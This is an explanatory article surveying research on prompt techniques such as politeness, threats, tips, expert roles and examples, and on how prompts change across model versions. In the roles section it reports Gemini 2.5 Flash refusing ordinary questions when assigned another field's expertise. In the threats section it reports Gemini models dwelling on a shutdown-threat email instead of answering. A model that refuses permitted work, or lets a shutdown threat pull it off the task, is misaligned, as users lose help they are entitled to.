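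Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, gained almost nothing from the phrase. The average score rose by 2.9 points for o3-mini and 3.1 for o4-mini and fell by 3.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the answers took 20% to 80% longer. The evidence therefore still supports the advice for models without this training, mainly when something else in the prompt would make them answer immediately.

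### Politeness, threats and tips

*Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at Wharton, 2025) tested politeness on the same 198 questions. One prompt began "Please answer the following question" and another "I order you to answer the following question". GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini answered every question 100 times with each prompt.

GPT-4o did 61 points better with "please" on one question and 63 points better with the order on another, but these differences largely canceled out over all 198 questions. The only significant difference between the two prompts was in GPT-4o mini, where "please" raised the share of questions it got right in most attempts by 6.6 percentage points.

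An invented example with five questions shows how this can happen. The numbers are correct answers out of 100.

| Question | "Please" | "I order you" | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 30 | −60 |
| 2 | 20 | 70 | +50 |
| 3 | 60 | 80 | +20 |
| 4 | 50 | 40 | −10 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Average | 64 | 64 | 0 |

The order changes the scores on four of the five questions by an average of 35 points, up or down, but the average score across all five stays at 64. Someone who tried only question 2 would conclude that models respond well to orders. Using the better prompt for each question would raise the average to 78, but the Wharton team found no way to predict which prompt that would be.

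Chance can't explain the largest swings in the real data. With 100 answers per prompt, random variation might produce a gap of about 20 points on one or two of the 198 questions, but not a gap of 60.

An instruction about format had a more consistent effect than politeness. When the team removed the sentence telling the model how to present its answer, the share of questions answered correctly all 100 times fell by 8.6 percentage points for GPT-4o and 12.1 for GPT-4o mini. The share that each model answered correctly most of the time hardly changed.

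The team then tested threats and rewards, partly because Google co-founder Sergey Brin had said that models tend to do better if people threaten them. In *I’ll pay you or I’ll kill you — but will you care?* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), they used prompts with threats to punch the model or kick a puppy, offers of a thousand or a trillion dollar tip, or a statement that the question was very important to the user's career. Five models answered each of the 198 science questions and 100 engineering questions 25 times per prompt.

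Only 15 of the 80 comparisons with a plain prompt were statistically significant, and 14 of those involved two Gemini Flash models. Some of the significant differences were drops in performance. One prompt included an email threatening to shut the model down, and the Gemini models sometimes discussed the email instead of answering the question. The largest gain was nearly 10 points, for Gemini 2.0 Flash on the engineering questions. That prompt combined an expert role, a mother with cancer and a promised payment of $1 billion, so the result doesn't show which element helped. The other models showed no comparable gain.

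Scores on individual questions again rose or fell by up to 36 points. But with so many questions and only 25 answers per prompt, some gaps that large could arise by chance, so the politeness test is better evidence for such swings.

These results give users no general reason to threaten, bribe or flatter a model to get more accurate answers. Neither test measured the tone of the replies, which could well depend on the tone of the prompt.

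### Roles

In their guides for developers, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all recommended assigning the model a role. *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested this advice on six models, using the 198 science questions and 300 questions on engineering, law and chemistry. The roles included world-class experts in eight fields, a layperson, a young child and a four-year-old who thinks the moon is made of cheese.

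No expert role reliably improved accuracy, even when the expertise matched the question. Gemini 2.0 Flash was an exception on the second set of questions, where the engineering expert role raised its score by 8.9 points, but the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no such gain. Roles with little knowledge often lowered accuracy. When given the role of an expert in another field, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused to answer in an average of 10.56 out of 25 attempts, usually on the grounds that it lacked the expertise.

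Every prompt in the test, including the one without a role, also told the model that it was "a very intelligent assistant", so the experiment measured the effect of adding a specific role to that general compliment. The team's earlier politeness study found no sign that removing this sentence noticeably affected average scores.

In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) tested 12 roles on six models, including Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, separating their effects on knowledge from their effects on style. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, accuracy was 71.6% without a role, 68.0% with a very short expert role and 66.3% with a long one. They suggest that a role pushes the model toward following instructions and away from recalling facts, but they did not test this explanation directly.

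On open-ended tasks, which a judge model scored out of 10, expert roles raised scores for writing and role-play, as well as for extracting information from a text (by 0.65 points) and answering science and engineering questions (by 0.60). They lowered coding scores by 0.65. One writing task was to draft an email asking a supervisor for feedback on a financial report. When given a writer's role, the model added a subject line, a more courteous opening and a list of specific points for the supervisor to consider, and its score rose from 7 to 9. Part of such a gain may come from the judge model's tendency to score structured answers higher, which Hu and colleagues mention as a reason for the better science scores.

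Long role descriptions improved style more than short ones did, but they also reduced factual accuracy more. Hu and colleagues therefore trained a small add-on to the model's weights, with a switch that activates a role's behavior only for requests where it helps.

Roles therefore still have support as a way to set tone and format. Lennart Meincke, who worked on all four Wharton studies, takes this view in Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn’t Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert*, calling roles immensely useful for some kinds of work but unnecessary for factual questions. But even for tone, a role may add little to a plain request, as Sahler and Jentzsch found when they asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to express emotions.

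### The same techniques on successive models

Most retests compare newer models with published results for older ones, so the tasks differ along with the models. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) gave the same programming tasks to an older and a newer model from each of three families. The models had to write Python functions taken from real projects, and automated tests checked whether they worked.

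Besides two examples and a request for step-by-step reasoning, the team tried a contrastive prompt, which includes both correct and incorrect explanations. They made the incorrect ones by shuffling elements such as variable names and numbers in correct explanations. The table shows how many of the 195 functions worked, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Plain request | Two examples | Step by step | Contrastive |
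|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.7 | 90.0 | 80.7 | 88.3 |
| GPT-4o | 82.7 | 85.0 | 81.0 | 90.3 |
| Qwen2 7B | 72.0 | 68.0 | 69.7 | 68.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.7 | 74.3 | 71.7 | 77.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 67.7 | 75.0 | 74.3 | 72.0 |
| Mistral-Large | 79.3 | 88.7 | 76.3 | 89.0 |

Step-by-step reasoning helped only Mistral-7B, and all three newer models did slightly worse with it. Examples lost most of their benefit between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, but they still helped Mistral-Large and went from harmful to slightly helpful in the Qwen family. A technique can therefore become less useful in one model family and more useful in another. The contrastive prompt gave the best result for all three newer models.

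The differences are small, and the study reports no significance tests for them. Mistral-Large has 123 billion weights and Mistral-7B has 7 billion, so comparing them tests size as much as version. All six models date from 2024 or earlier, because the team wanted models trained before the tasks became public.

A broader evaluation, *Pitfalls in Evaluating Inference-Time Methods for Improving LLM Reliability* (Jerge and Evans, 2025), similarly found that methods that substantially improve weaker models often fail to make stronger ones more reliable.

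### Choosing the instructions by test

In *Empirical Prompt Engineering for Construct Identification with Large Language Models*, Anglin, Milan and colleagues (2026) compared these techniques with a more basic choice, the content of the instructions. They had GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, and the older Llama 3.3 decide whether a text expressed gratitude, positive meaning making or a negative core belief. Positive meaning making is describing a benefit that came from a bad experience. A negative core belief is a sweeping negative judgment of oneself, other people or the world.

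The team wrote several versions of each part of the instructions, such as the concept's definition, the task description and the rules for borderline cases. Software combined these at random into 50 prompts per concept. The team tested all 50 on one set of human-labeled texts, then compared the best and worst on another set.

They scored the prompts with F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of texts flagged by the model that people had also flagged, and recall is the share of texts flagged by people that the model also flagged.

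F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose people flagged 20 texts and the model flags 25, of which 15 match. Precision is 0.60, recall is 0.75 and F1 is 0.67.

| Concept and model | Worst prompt | Best prompt | Best prompt with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gratitude, GPT-5.4 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Gratitude, Llama 3.3 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Meaning making, GPT-5.4 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
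| Meaning making, Llama 3.3 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Core beliefs, GPT-5.4 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Core beliefs, Llama 3.3 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

The best prompt beat the worst by an average of 0.16 in these figures (the paper gives 0.17). Adding the best of 50 sets of examples added another 0.03. After that, roles added 0.01 on average, while step-by-step reasoning and explained examples slightly lowered the score. Automatically rewriting the prompt helped mainly when the starting prompt was poor.

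Comparing the best prompt with the worst exaggerates how much a careful writer can gain. The best prompt beat the median prompt in five of the six cases, but the difference was statistically significant in only two. The samples were also small, with only 65 examples of core beliefs in the comparison set.

Almost every part of the instructions had both benefits and drawbacks. One rule told GPT-5.4 not to count negative statements about specific individuals as core beliefs. Prompts with this rule averaged 0.11 higher precision and 0.13 lower recall. Of the 71 parts the team examined, only three raised both measures, and only by 0.01. A good prompt balanced strict and generous rules, and the researchers could find that balance only by testing.

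The study still supports giving examples, even to a model from 2026, but the choice of examples matters. Adding well-chosen examples to the worst prompt for core beliefs raised GPT-5.4's score from 0.55 to 0.81, while many other sets of examples lowered scores. The examples probably helped because psychologists use "core belief" in a narrow sense that a model can't infer from everyday language. The study tested sorting texts, not writing them, but a company's idea of a "friendly" tone may be just as specific.

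### How people adapt to a better model

Instructions that suit one model may leave part of a newer model's ability unused. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, measured how much people gain by changing their prompts. The 3,750 participants used one of OpenAI's image generators, DALL-E 2 or DALL-E 3, without knowing which, and each wrote at least ten prompts. About half tried to reproduce a given picture, and the others designed a logo for an imaginary organization.

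In the copying task, software measured how closely each image resembled the original. Participants using DALL-E 3 scored 0.19 standard deviations higher. They also wrote 24% longer, more descriptive prompts, although nobody had told them to.

To separate the two causes of the improvement, the researchers ran the prompts written for DALL-E 2 on DALL-E 3 as well. If Q is the quality of the images, the total gain splits into two parts:

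model effect = Q(DALL-E 3, old prompts) − Q(DALL-E 2, old prompts)

prompting effect = Q(DALL-E 3, new prompts) − Q(DALL-E 3, old prompts)

People wrote the old prompts for DALL-E 2 and the new ones for DALL-E 3. In the copying task, the better model and the prompting effect each accounted for about half of the gain. In the logo task, the better model accounted for more than 90% and the prompting effect for only about 7%. A model judged the logos in pairs, because people disagreed too much about which were better.

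GPT-4 rewrote some participants' DALL-E 3 prompts without their knowledge, usually by adding detail. The rewriting slightly improved the logos but substantially reduced the gain in the copying task, where the added details could conflict with the picture people were trying to match.

The percentages may not carry over to text, but the contrast between the tasks probably does, because a writer who wants a specific result has to specify more than one who will accept any good result.

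### From wording to context

Developers also adapt their prompts to new models, sometimes by deleting most of the text. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (July 24, 2026) reports that the company removed over 80% of the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent, for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. The company found "no measurable loss" on its coding evaluations.

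The old prompt's rule on code comments was to write none by default and never more than one short line. The new prompt's rule is to "Write code that reads like the surrounding code" and match its comment density, naming and idiom. According to Anthropic, older models wrote many incorrect comments without a strict rule, so the company accepted that the rule would sometimes be wrong, for example for complex code that needed a long explanation. Newer models can judge from the surrounding code when to comment and how much.

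Strict rules also clashed with other parts of the context. In records of its own staff's use of Claude Code, Anthropic found requests with both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments", because the system prompt, the project's files and the user's messages contained different instructions. The model could usually work out what the user wanted, but it needed more reasoning to do so.

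Anthropic also reversed its advice to give examples of how to use tools, such as a program that keeps a to-do list. It now finds that examples confine the newest models to a narrow range of approaches, and recommends designing the tool so that its options make its use clear. For example, a status field that allows only "pending", "in_progress" and "completed" suggests how to use the list. This advice concerns tools, so it doesn't contradict the finding that examples help to define an unfamiliar psychological concept. The company also deleted repeated instructions, which earlier models had sometimes needed.

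This is one company's account of one coding product. Anthropic gives no scores, so readers can't tell how small a loss its evaluations could have detected, and tests of whether code works might miss a decline in the style of comments or explanations. Less instruction disappeared than the size of the cut implies, because Anthropic moved its guidance on code review and verification into separate files that the model opens when needed, and some instructions on tools into the tools' descriptions. Anthropic reports the result only for its more advanced models, so weaker ones may still need the old rules.

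Anthropic uses the term "context engineering" for deciding everything the model receives: the system prompt, project files, stored memories, tool descriptions, reference material and the user's request. Most of this material has to serve many requests that the developer can't foresee, so narrow rules are risky.

Anthropic uses the term "progressive disclosure" for opening files only when a task calls for them. This keeps irrelevant instructions out of the context. It should also reduce how much a long context dilutes the model's attention, although Anthropic doesn't report a test of this. The method depends on the model opening the files it needs, so an instruction that applies to every reply, such as a rule about tone, still belongs in the system prompt.

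As reference material, Anthropic recommends a concrete version of the wanted result over a description of it. A working mockup of a web page generally leads to a better design than a written description or a screenshot. For matters of taste, Anthropic suggests a rubric, a list of criteria that a separate agent can use to check the work. It advises developers to leave out of a project's standing notes whatever Claude can learn from the code, and to record the project's peculiarities, such as a rule that all type definitions belong in one file.
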